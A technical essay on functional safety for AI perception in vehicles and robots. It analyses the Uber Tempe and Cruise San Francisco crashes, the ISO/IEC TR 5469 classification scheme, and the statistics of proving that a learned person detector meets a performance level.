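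So the boundary was definite here too. It is highly foreseeable that people will cross a road in the wrong place, and Uber made handling this the operators' job rather than the software's. That could be defensible in a test programme, but only if the operator was reliably watching.

### Suppressing false alarms

Braking hard for objects that aren't there is also dangerous, because a driver behind may not stop in time. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The records don't attribute these collisions to false alarms, but they make the worry about needless braking understandable.

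Uber addressed the problem with a delay it called action suppression. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or required the braking to build up faster than 5 m/s³. It then waited one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was expected to take over during that second but got no signal that it had begun.

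If the danger remained after the second had passed and the permitted braking could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The NTSB accepts that a short suppression may be technically reasonable, but objects mainly to combining it with a design that does not brake just to reduce the impact. In Tempe, the car travelled about 19 m during the delay. In the separation distance formula, such a delay would count as reaction time.

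Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², which is longer than the 1.2 seconds left before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car 22 m from Herzberg when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once, within its own limits, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. It needed about 42 m to stop under those limits, so it would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At that moment, the software classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would ride along the next lane.

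### The factory brakes

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands that both systems sent at once.

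Volvo later simulated what the factory system would have done. It ran 20 versions of the approach, varying Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions because the braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

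These are a manufacturer's results for its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The standard car would probably have saved her life or at least hit her at a much lower speed.

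In the simulation, the factory system first identified her as being on a collision course at 50 m, less than half the distance at which Uber's radar had detected her. It still did better because it could brake hard as soon as braking was needed, so it would not have needed to predict a collision at 5.6 seconds before impact.

### The operator

Uber had turned off the car's factory automatic braking and limited its own system's emergency braking, so it relied on the person in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up only in the last second.

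The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the automated system. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing.

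Even accepting that finding, Uber had arguably given the operator a job that people do badly. The investigators themselves note that research consistently finds humans very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and less likely to notice failures the rarer they are. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, although its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

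### What a component failure analysis would find

In a component failure analysis, engineers work out how each part could fail and what would follow. For this car, they would list a dead lidar, a blocked camera, a computer that stops recording and brakes that don't respond. None of these happened. Investigators found no relevant mechanical defects, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

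The same analysis could well find the radar interference and the clash between two sets of braking commands. Uber and Volvo had found both, and dealt with them by switching off the system that might have prevented the death. A wider analysis that treated the operator as part of the system should also have found that she might stop paying attention.

It would probably miss the interaction between labels and tracking history. Unstable labels need not be dangerous if the software keeps the object's tracking history, and discarding that history does no harm if the labels stay the same, so reviewers who looked at the classifier and the path predictor separately could have accepted both. It would also overlook the lack of a goal for jaywalkers and the one-second delay, because both were part of the intended function and could not show up as failures.

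Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, point out that failure-focused methods don't explicitly assess whether the intended functions are safe. They adapt a method from the chemical industry in which analysts apply prompts, called guidewords, to each flow of information. "Late" covers an object that the system identifies too late to behave safely. They add "Intermittent" for an object that the system detects in some images but not others, or labels differently from image to image, and use Tempe to illustrate both guidewords.

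The prompts would have directed engineers to the right question, but someone would still have had to know that the software erased an object's history when it gave the object a new label. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that whether a deviation is hazardous depends on the design and the situation. They wrote their example after the crash, so it can't show that the method would have caught the problem in 2017. They also mistakenly write that the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, when the label was "bicycle".

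### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber had removed action suppression. The car could brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and its deceleration could increase four times as fast, at up to 20 m/s³. With that limit, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the speed in Tempe to a little over 20 mph, by the same rough calculation.

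Uber now left the factory warning and braking systems on. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority in which circumstances. Within nine months, this solved a problem that had seemed reason enough to disable a safety system. Uber also went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

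When Uber ran the crash data through its software of September 2018, the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started to brake more than four seconds before it. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on the case it had studied most closely. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual report from the same investigation, adds that the new version contained other changes, so the result does not show how much the retained history contributed.

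Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, a result that holds for speeds up to 25 mph, the new maximum. The lower speed was itself a strong safety measure because it shortened the braking distance and made the car less dependent on predicting where people would be several seconds ahead. At 0.92 g, the braking ability police measured for the car on N. Mill Avenue, the braking distance is about 22 m from 45 mph and about 7 m from 25 mph.

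### San Francisco, 2023

Later collisions can show whether this kind of error has persisted, although many involve no misrecognition. In Santa Monica, a Waymo robotaxi braking from 17 mph hit a child who had run out between queuing cars, causing minor injuries. The preliminary findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) give no sign that the software had mistaken her for something else.

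A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a closer match. A driverless car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran over a woman and stopped. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, she had fallen out of the lidar's view. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over to the kerb. The car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at 7.7 mph. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not register this because it had estimated the car's position incorrectly.

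Her feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera from the impact to the final stop. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked her, and that the engineering firm Exponent found no problem with the sensors or the maintenance of the car. Cruise commissioned the investigation, as Koopman (2024) points out in an analysis of the crash that relies on it. The federal road safety regulator had opened an inquiry that October into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, and later closed it (ABC News, *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis*).

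As in Tempe, working sensors detected a person, the software did not recognise her, and the car then carried out a response designed for a different situation. The specific fault was different, because the software never started tracking her and so had no history for changing labels to erase.

The Cruise crash also raises a difficulty with safe states that Tempe did not. Pulling out of traffic is normally sensible for a damaged car, but this car had a person underneath, so the only safe response was to stay still. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA's summary of the recall notice, the car might pull over when it should remain stationary, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

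## ISO/IEC TR 5469: can a learned component be given a safety rating?

Some engineers would keep learned software out of safety functions altogether to prevent misrecognition like that in Tempe and San Francisco. Atsushi Oshiro and Josep Plassa argue for this in *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, a white paper from the Japanese automation company Omron. Oshiro is an engineer specialising in AI and robot control. Plassa sits on ISO and IEC committees for robot safety and markets Omron's safety products in Europe, so he knows the standards well but also has a commercial interest in conventional equipment.

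### Omron's objection

A two-channel safety controller detects faults by comparing the channels' outputs. If the outputs differ for the same input, at least one channel has failed. Oshiro and Plassa argue that this comparison doesn't work for AI, which they treat as stochastic. If the same input can give different results at different times, a difference between the channels does not prove a fault.

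Oshiro and Plassa consider whether combining several models would help. In bagging, developers train models on different samples of the data and let them vote, which resembles parallel safety channels. In boosting, each model corrects the errors of the one before, which resembles a single channel. They prefer bagging but maintain that even its result does not show whether the system is healthy. They add that engineers usually check only the final output of a deep neural network, so a fault in an intermediate layer may go unnoticed.

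They also object that functional safety calculations assume a constant failure rate. A model's error rate changes with its inputs, and nobody can guarantee that a factory's inputs will resemble the training data. They regard a good score on a test set as one sample at one point in time. They conclude that AI should be used only to improve production and kept out of the safety-related parts of a robot's control system.

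### Random outputs and wrong answers

The argument about comparing channels confuses randomness in the output with uncertainty about whether the output is correct. A trained network whose weights no longer change is a fixed calculation, so it normally gives the same score for the same image every time, on either computer. Some developers build random steps into a model, and some processors add numbers in varying order, which alters the last decimals, but engineers can avoid both. If they do, a difference between two computers running the same network on the same image points to a hardware fault. An error-detecting code can also reveal a changed weight wherever it is stored, so a fault in a middle layer need not stay hidden.

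The answer may still be wrong. Both computers will give the worker crouching behind her pallet the same low score every time. The randomness comes from the warehouse, where nobody knows in advance who will crouch behind what.

Oshiro and Plassa are therefore right that agreement between channels does not prove the system is healthy, though not for the reason they give. Agreement shows that the computers work, not that the network has recognised everybody. Using two different networks doesn't fully solve this, because a disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong, and how much the second one helps depends on how often both miss the same person. Separate cameras also cause disagreements when nothing is broken. With a threshold of 0.5, a person who scores 0.52 from one angle and 0.48 from the other is detected in one channel and missed in the other. The robot can stop whenever either channel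 reports a person, but it will then make more needless stops.

The argument about failure rates is stronger. Suppose 99% of the people who approach a robot walk upright and the detector misses one in 100,000 of them, while 1% crouch and it misses one in 100 of those. Its average miss rate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

If the plant moves the robot to an aisle with low shelves, where 10% of people crouch, the rate becomes

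0.90 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.10 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻³.

The rate has risen about ninefold, with the same network on the same hardware.

But safety engineers have never relied on a constant failure rate to judge software. A mistake in an ordinary program, like any systematic fault, causes failures only on certain inputs, which may be common at one site and rare at another. If a varying error rate disqualified a component, it would disqualify the program in every safety controller. Engineers accept such programs because they can review them against a specification. A learned detector has no complete specification to review, which is a narrower objection than Omron's but harder to answer.

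Statistical testing can fill part of the gap. If a detector makes no miss in n independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. Suppose people approach a robot ten times an hour, and its builders want fewer than one missed person per million hours. That rate is the upper limit for dangerous failures at PL d, although performance levels do not formally count misses of this kind, so the comparison only indicates scale. The builders would need a miss rate below one in ten million approaches, and to demonstrate it they would have to test about 30 million approaches without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only where people look and behave much as they did in the test.

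So a builder cannot obtain a rating for a learned detector by comparing channels or adding up the failure rates of parts. That is a good reason to demand other evidence, but it doesn't rule out a rating based on such evidence.

### The scheme in TR 5469

For a long time, the standards gave developers little help with rating the safety of learned components. *AI at work* (2021) reports that a 2020 ISO and IEC overview of trustworthy AI, TR 24028, referred developers of safety-critical functions only to classic devices such as light barriers. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), states that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI. According to *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a committee on AI prepared TR 5469 in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted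 the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

TR 5469 covers three situations:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that finds people and triggers the stop.
- Conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, such as a laser scanner on a robot with a learned controller.
- AI as a tool for designing and developing safety functions.

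It deals only with safeguards. It offers no method for using AI in inherently safe design or in the warnings and instructions for users.

Engineers first assign a TR 5469 usage level, which describes how closely the AI is connected to the safety function. The robot examples in this table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and able to make its decisions | A network triggers the protective stop |
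| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A network checks the safety camera for dirt |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that may decide automatically | A tool generates the program of a speed limiter |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool helps to design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner's routes change how often the scanner must stop the robot |
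| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect on it | Software on a separate computer counts finished parts |

They also assign the AI to a technology class based on how well they can show that it has the required properties. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. A simple linear function whose values an engineer sets by hand can qualify. In Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, existing standards are not enough, and engineers know of no additional methods that would achieve that reduction.

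At levels A1 to C, engineers can apply existing standards to a Class I component and must meet extra requirements for a Class II component, but there is no known way to reduce the risk sufficiently for a Class III component. At level D, engineers can use any class because they rely on the separation. TR 5469 allows a component to learn only during development at levels A1 to C, and also in use at level D.

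A single detector can contain elements of different classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. Engineers can review the libraries in the usual way, as Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. Conventional safety work on the libraries is still worthwhile, but it cannot show that the model recognises people.

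### Extra evidence for Class II

For a Class II component, engineers consider three stages: acquiring data, training the model and producing outputs. At each stage they name the properties they want (such as robustness to small changes in the image), choose methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the result. In an example about road images, two people label each image independently and a third relabels a random 10%, which helps reveal labelling errors.

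TR 5469 ties the data to the hazard analysis. Engineers check whether the data include every dangerous scenario they have identified, whether the test data cover reasonable variations of each, whether there are enough sufficiently varied examples, and whether the results stay stable under changes that should make no difference. For the worker behind the pallet, they would need pictures of people crouching, in different clothes, light and positions, and evidence that the system still detects all of them when the images are slightly blurred. The check depends on the hazard analysis, so if nobody has thought of crouching, it will not reveal that the data lack it.

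Besides better data, TR 5469 describes three ways to build a system around an unreliable model. A conventional back-up can take over, which for a robot may just mean cutting the power. A supervisor can restrict the model to actions known to be safe. Or several models can check one another, preferably models built by different teams with different training data, labelling rules and sensors.

Back-ups, supervisors and redundancy each have a weakness. A back-up needs a monitor to trigger the switch, but classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, so a monitor that relies on confidence may not react. If a supervisor's limits are very tight, the model ends up imitating the supervisor and adds little. Several models can share a blind spot, so under TR 5469, engineers who rely on redundancy should show that common causes will not make the networks fail together. On this point, TR 5469 is closer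 to Omron than their conclusions suggest.

The boundary between Class II and Class III depends on whether engineers can find methods that work for the application. The same network might be Class II in a warehouse with constant lighting and Class III on a busy street, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about which class applies.

### Three robot functions in the scheme

**A learned person detector that triggers the stop** belongs at level A1, because an AI decision directly controls a safety function. TR 5469 includes a similar case, a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the distance to each point in the scene. Conventional software turns those distances into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation, and sends a stop signal to the motor if it finds one. TR 5469 rates the network A1 and Class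 II.

That network measures distance and does not have to recognise people, so it can't mistake a person for a pallet, though it can get a distance wrong. A detector that has to tell people from pallets has this additional problem, and the example doesn't show whether it would also be Class II. The example also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It raises the question of how many training images are sufficient, and its verification criteria include test plans, independently reviewed results and a rule for when to stop testing, but it gives no figures for any of them. A company could follow it carefully and still not know whether it had reached PL c or PL d.

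**A learned path planner behind a conventional scanner** is probably level C. The scanner stops the robot, but the planner's route affects how often it has to, and TR 5469 gives a change in demand on a safety system as its example of level C. Suppose the scanner's stop fails on one demand in 100,000. If the planner keeps to quiet aisles and causes two stops an hour, a stop will fail about once in 50,000 hours of running. Taking short cuts past workstations and causing 20 stops an hour would reduce that to about once in 5,000 hours.

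A designer could argue for level D by making the scanner dependable enough for the worst route the planner could choose and running it on separate hardware that the planner cannot alter. Builders have a strong incentive to claim D, because at C a planner so complex that it falls into Class III has no known route to approval, while at D its class makes no difference and it may even learn on site.

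*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that gives operators a better picture of how leaking gas may spread, while an independent emergency shutdown runs on conventional logic. The paper places the AI at level D, which lets the designers update it in use. The AI looks more like level C, because even if the two computers are completely separate, an operator who trusts an optimistic forecast may respond later to a leak and leave more for the shutdown system to do.

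**A learned diagnostic tool** is level A2 if it runs inside the safety system but cannot make that system's decisions. TR 5469 cautions that the assessment can change with the tool's role, since some diagnostics are essential to safety and others contribute little. A tool that checks the safety camera for dirt is important to safety if the builder counts it towards diagnostic coverage. If the builder claims that the system detects 90% of dangerous failures but it detects only 70%, the coverage drops from medium to low. If the same tool only reminds a cleaner to wipe the lens, and the builder claims no coverage for it, it could move to level C.

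### From advice to requirements

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives developers guidance but sets no requirements that a product can meet or fail. Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out that it also has no specific quantitative mapping to safety integrity levels for AI. An engineer can use the report to identify the right questions, but a customer who wants a PL d protective stop will need evidence from another source.

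ISO and IEC are now developing a technical specification, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, to follow TR 5469. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, and the scope has not changed from the original document. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* states that developers should use Part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 1 will therefore supplement ISO 13849 for robot builders.

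ISO and IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects on 6 May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any of the three parts by October 2026. Publication alone will not make the specification compulsory, but buyers could write it into contracts and assessors could check a product against it.

Carmakers already have a document of this kind, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which covers AI in road vehicles and includes a clause on requirements for conformity. It builds on ISO 26262, the functional safety series for cars, and researchers have tried its life cycle on a person detector for machinery.

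### Whether a protective stop may depend on AI

Many practitioners would rather not wait for better methods. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an article in the trade magazine EHS Today, accepts AI for navigation and routing but says the system that stops the robot must be independent of the AI and follow defined, verifiable logic. It mainly warns that AI may behave unpredictably in unusual situations, and that nobody may be able to explain afterwards why a 3,000-pound (1,360 kg) vehicle did not stop.

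This is sound advice for a robot that can do its work behind a scanner, because the scanner is simpler to test and the builder does not have to prove what a network has learned. But the article also describes a 2018 accident at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey that points to a limit of the rule. A robot punctured a can of bear repellent, more than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot had done what it was designed to do, but its safety system took no account of what it was carrying. Verifiable logic can also fail to protect people from a hazard that nobody included in the design.

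Engineers disagreed over the same question on a system safety mailing list in October 2025. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify taking the risk. He thought an engineer might at some point have to justify *not* using AI that would have prevented an accident. He said some colleagues think that point will never come, while others believe it already has for applications with simpler inputs than a self-driving car's.

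Chambers (2025), a safety engineer with 50 years of experience, disagreed in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He argued that nobody fully understands how these systems work and that the most effective way to manage the risk is to remove the AI. He expected trustworthy networks to arrive eventually, though, and he was writing mainly about road vehicles and the highest integrity levels, so his objection carries less weight for a slow warehouse robot than for a car.

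The best reply to both Chambers and EHS Today builds on Kindermann's point that leaving AI out also creates safety risks. A laser scanner that watches a flat plane near the floor may miss somebody leaning into the robot's path from a shelf. A plant may also switch off a scanner that stops the robot for every box. If a camera with a learned detector catches 95% of the people the scanner cannot detect, it prevents accidents, even though a 5% miss rate is far too high for any performance level.

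A builder can get that benefit without having to trust the network. The robot stops if either the scanner or the detector signals a danger, and the detector cannot cancel the scanner's stop. The risk assessment does not count the detector's contribution, so the scanner and the other conventional measures must reduce the risk sufficiently on their own. TR 5469 allows for this at level C, which includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable.

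This arrangement helps only where the conventional measures are already sufficient. It does not help a robot that has to approach pallets but stop for people, because the builder wants the detector to override a scanner that cannot distinguish between them. If the plant's operators later shorten the scanner's protective field because they expect the camera to detect people, the detector becomes part of the safety function and needs the evidence required for level A1.

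## Fraunhofer's person detector: specifying and testing a safety function that recognises people

A robot arm that must stop for people but keep working when a vehicle passes needs the evidence that TR 5469 calls for at level A1, because its protective stop depends on a network distinguishing people from vehicles. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich tried to develop such a safety function and recorded each step in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026). They note that the institute also helps to draft ISO/IEC TS 22440.

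The researchers' robot arm stands in a laboratory that imitates a production hall. Trained workers walk around it freely, sometimes carrying tool boxes, and driverless carts (automated guided vehicles, or AGVs) bring goods past it. A scanner that reacts to every object would stop the arm for both workers and carts. The researchers want it to stop only for people, because they do not regard a collision between the arm and a cart as a safety hazard. That is mostly reasonable, but it overlooks the possibility that the arm could knock a heavy load off a cart onto somebody's foot. They also assume that the carts have conventional safeguards.

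### A requirement without a definition of a person

Kurzidem and colleagues follow the life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, because they found no comparable method for machinery. Developers set safety requirements, collect data, choose algorithms, measure performance and look for ways to fix the weaknesses they find. They repeat these steps until they have enough evidence for a safety argument.

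The researchers derived their top requirement from a risk assessment under ISO 12100 and ISO 13849: "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel." They divided it into smaller goals and assigned each to a part of the system. Some goals were mechanical, such as guarding part of the arm's reach. The learned model's goal was a "sufficiently low" rate of missed people within the operational design domain (ODD). The researchers took "sufficiently low" to mean PL b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

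The allocation affects how hard the rest of the work is. If a fence covers the side where people most often walk, the detector has fewer chances to miss somebody. But Kurzidem and colleagues found no way to start by deriving a definite performance figure for the model from the top requirement, and they advise developers to work towards one gradually.

The main difficulty is that nobody can write a complete specification of what a human looks like to a camera. A rule such as "an upright shape between 1.4 and 2.1 metres tall" excludes a worker crouching behind a pallet, and a looser rule would also match coat racks. Developers use machine learning for this task because they can't write the rule. The training images serve as the specification instead, so a reviewer can only judge whether they cover the people who will come near the robot arm. The reviewer may have to revise that judgement each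 time the detector misses somebody.

### Writing down the operating conditions

The ODD gives the researchers a way to organise those images. They modelled its structure on a specification for automated driving and grouped the conditions under three headings:

- environment, such as dust, temperature and light
- dynamic elements, meaning people, vehicles and the things people carry
- scenery, such as the layout of the hall, the background and anything that hides or shades a person

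They left out vibration and electromagnetic interference, on the assumption that other measures deal with them.

One entry sets limits on human movement: 1,600 mm/s for walking, 2,000 mm/s for arms and legs, and 2,000 mm/s² for acceleration. The researchers recorded the assumption that these limits hold for everyone the safety function protects. The walking limit is the same 1.6 m/s used in the separation distance example. A worker who runs at 3 m/s is outside the ODD, but the arm can still hit him. In the 0.4 seconds that the robot in that example needed to react and stop, he would cover 1.2 m instead of 0.64 m. The builder must either keep people from running near the arm or allow for a higher speed.

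Kurzidem and colleagues expect the list to change. If the detector turns out to be sensitive to a condition they left out or didn't know about, they add the condition and collect images of it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) takes a similar approach, with subclauses on refining the definition of the inputs and on collecting data in the field, retraining and re-approval. The Fraunhofer study, however, stops before deployment.

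Revising the ODD is a sensible response to an indefinite system boundary, but it means that developers learn where the boundary lies partly from failures. A builder whose detector misses crouching people could also abuse the process by writing "workers stand upright" into the ODD, so that these misses no longer count as failures. Workers would still bend down to tie their shoes, and ISO 12100 requires the designer to account for such foreseeable behaviour.

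### Cameras, images and algorithms

Three ceiling cameras record the arm in colour and depth from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera may still be clearly visible to the others. The researchers looked for situations in which ordinary detectors perform poorly, recorded more examples, and drew boxes around the people and carts in the images.

The detector uses publicly available object detection networks to recognise people. It also has a conventional motion detection program as a fallback, because a person whom the networks miss due to an odd pose or unfamiliar clothes will usually still move. The depth images make the motion detection more stable.

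### Recall, precision and the threshold

To evaluate a detector, engineers compare its output with what was really there. A table of the four possible outcomes is called a confusion matrix. This one uses invented numbers for 1,000 situations:

| | Detector reports a person | Detector reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Person present | 180 | 20 |
| Nobody present | 40 | 760 |

Recall is the share of people present that the detector finds, here 180 / (180 + 20) = 0.90. The miss rate is the remainder, 0.10. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, here 180 / (180 + 40) ≈ 0.82.

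The matrix depends on the score threshold. If the engineers lower it from 0.5 to 0.3, the detector might find 190 of the 200 people but raise 120 false alarms, which would raise recall to 0.95 and lower precision to 0.61. For a protective stop, recall is more important than precision. Precision also depends on how many people are present. With the original threshold and only 20 people, the detector would find 18 of them and still raise 40 false alarms, so precision would drop to 0.31 although the detector had not changed.

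A confidence threshold is easy to set in the wrong direction. In *Monitoring RAS operation*, which gives guidance on monitoring robot cells with cameras, Wang, Wang and colleagues discard every classification with a confidence below 80% and describe this as a way to ensure safety. For detecting the operator, this makes the system less safe, because it ignores a person detected with 79% confidence. They point out that later images in a video can make up for a miss in one image, and they warn against relying on their system as the sole protection.

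Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured how much the threshold matters for real detectors. They ran eight of them on 34,720 street images from 31 European cities, which contained 194,909 pedestrians at least 60 pixels tall. These are the miss rates of five of the detectors:

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
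| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

The two YOLOv12 models are general object detectors, while the other three specialise in pedestrians. At threshold 0 the software keeps every candidate box, however unlikely, so a robot using that setting would probably hardly ever move. The table also shows that the threshold's effect depends on the network. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 roughly triples the miss rate of YOLOv12-S but adds only about five percentage points to that of MGAN.

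### One person in four

Kurzidem and colleagues tested their model on 2,520 images in which they had marked 7,532 people. The model missed 1,897 of these people, a miss rate of 0.2518.

The researchers deliberately included hard cases, such as people who were partly hidden or fully covered, and the figure describes the network's raw output, so the detector would probably miss a smaller share of people on an ordinary shift. Nobody can calculate that share from the test, because the researchers don't know how often each hard case would occur in a real plant.

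The Fraunhofer researchers propose combining successive images to get from one miss in four to PL b. If the arm stops as soon as the network finds the person in any of n images, the system fails only when the network misses the person in all n. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.2518ⁿ, which is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for eight images and 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ for nine, so it takes nine images to get below 10⁻⁵.

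The researchers say this result holds only if the images are statistically independent, which they equate with having no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies. They then show two functional insufficiencies of their own detector. In one picture a person bends down to tie a shoe, and in the other a box hides most of the person carrying it. Both situations last for many images. The detector therefore doesn't meet the condition, and the calculation can't count as evidence that it reaches PL b.

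Suppose instead that 5% of the people near the arm hold a pose in which the network never detects them, and that it misses each other person in 21% of images, independently from one image to the next. The average miss rate per image is still about 0.25, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.21 ≈ 0.25. After nine images, the probability that the network has missed a given one of the other people in all nine is below one in a million. The system's overall miss rate is still 5%, because it hasn't detected the people in the difficult pose, and more images won't lower that rate until they change pose.

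Waiting for nine images also takes time. At 30 images a second, the ninth arrives 0.27 seconds after the first. At the speeds in the separation distance example, the person and the robot come about 0.7 m closer in that time. The detector in the confusion matrix also gives a false alarm in 5% of empty situations, and nine independent tries would raise this to 37%.

### From misses to dangerous failures per hour

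The comparison with PL b has another flaw, which independent images would not cure. The figure of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ is the probability of a miss in one set of nine images, whereas the limit for PL b is a rate per hour. To convert one into the other, engineers need to know how often people come near the arm:

dangerous failures per hour = misses per encounter × encounters per hour

An encounter here is one occasion when a person comes close enough for the arm to hurt them. A miss is an encounter in which the detector does not report the person in time for the arm to stop. The calculation assumes that no other safeguard stops the arm.

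With ten encounters an hour, each decided by one set of nine images, the Fraunhofer figure becomes 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range of PL a even if all the misses are independent. The detector has far more opportunities to fail when a worker stands beside the arm for the whole hour. At 30 images a second, an hour contains 12,000 sets of nine, so the detector would miss the worker in a full set about once in 20 hours. This is dangerous if the arm restarts by itself as soon as the detector reports nobody, because the worker may still be within reach. If somebody has to press a reset button outside the area first, a short gap in detection does no harm.

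Testers can avoid the problem of dependent images by counting whole encounters. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) does this for a cane with a camera for people with impaired vision. The cane's detector had a recall of 0.91 over about 120 indoor encounters with people standing in controlled light. On a robot with ten encounters an hour, a miss rate of 0.09 would mean 0.9 missed people per hour, 90,000 times the limit for PL b. A test of 120 encounters is also far too small to support a safety rating, because even with no misses it would only show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 2.5%.

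### Three million hours

Engineers could skip the conversion and simply run the robot, counting the hours without a dangerous miss. If such misses occur at a constant average rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the engineers need a test so long that a rate of λ would have a probability of only 5% of producing no miss:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 / λ

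For a rate of one in a million per hour, T is about 3 million hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years, and a hundred robots would need about three and a half. At ten approaches an hour, this agrees with the 30 million approaches calculated for TR 5469. The weaker limit of PL b requires 300,000 hours, or 34 years for one robot. If one dangerous miss occurs during the test, the required time rises from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

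The hours must also be representative of the place where the robot will work, and if the developers retrain the network halfway, the earlier hours apply to a different detector. The testers also need a separate, reliable record of who was there, because when the detector overlooks a person and the arm happens not to touch them, no injury reveals the miss.

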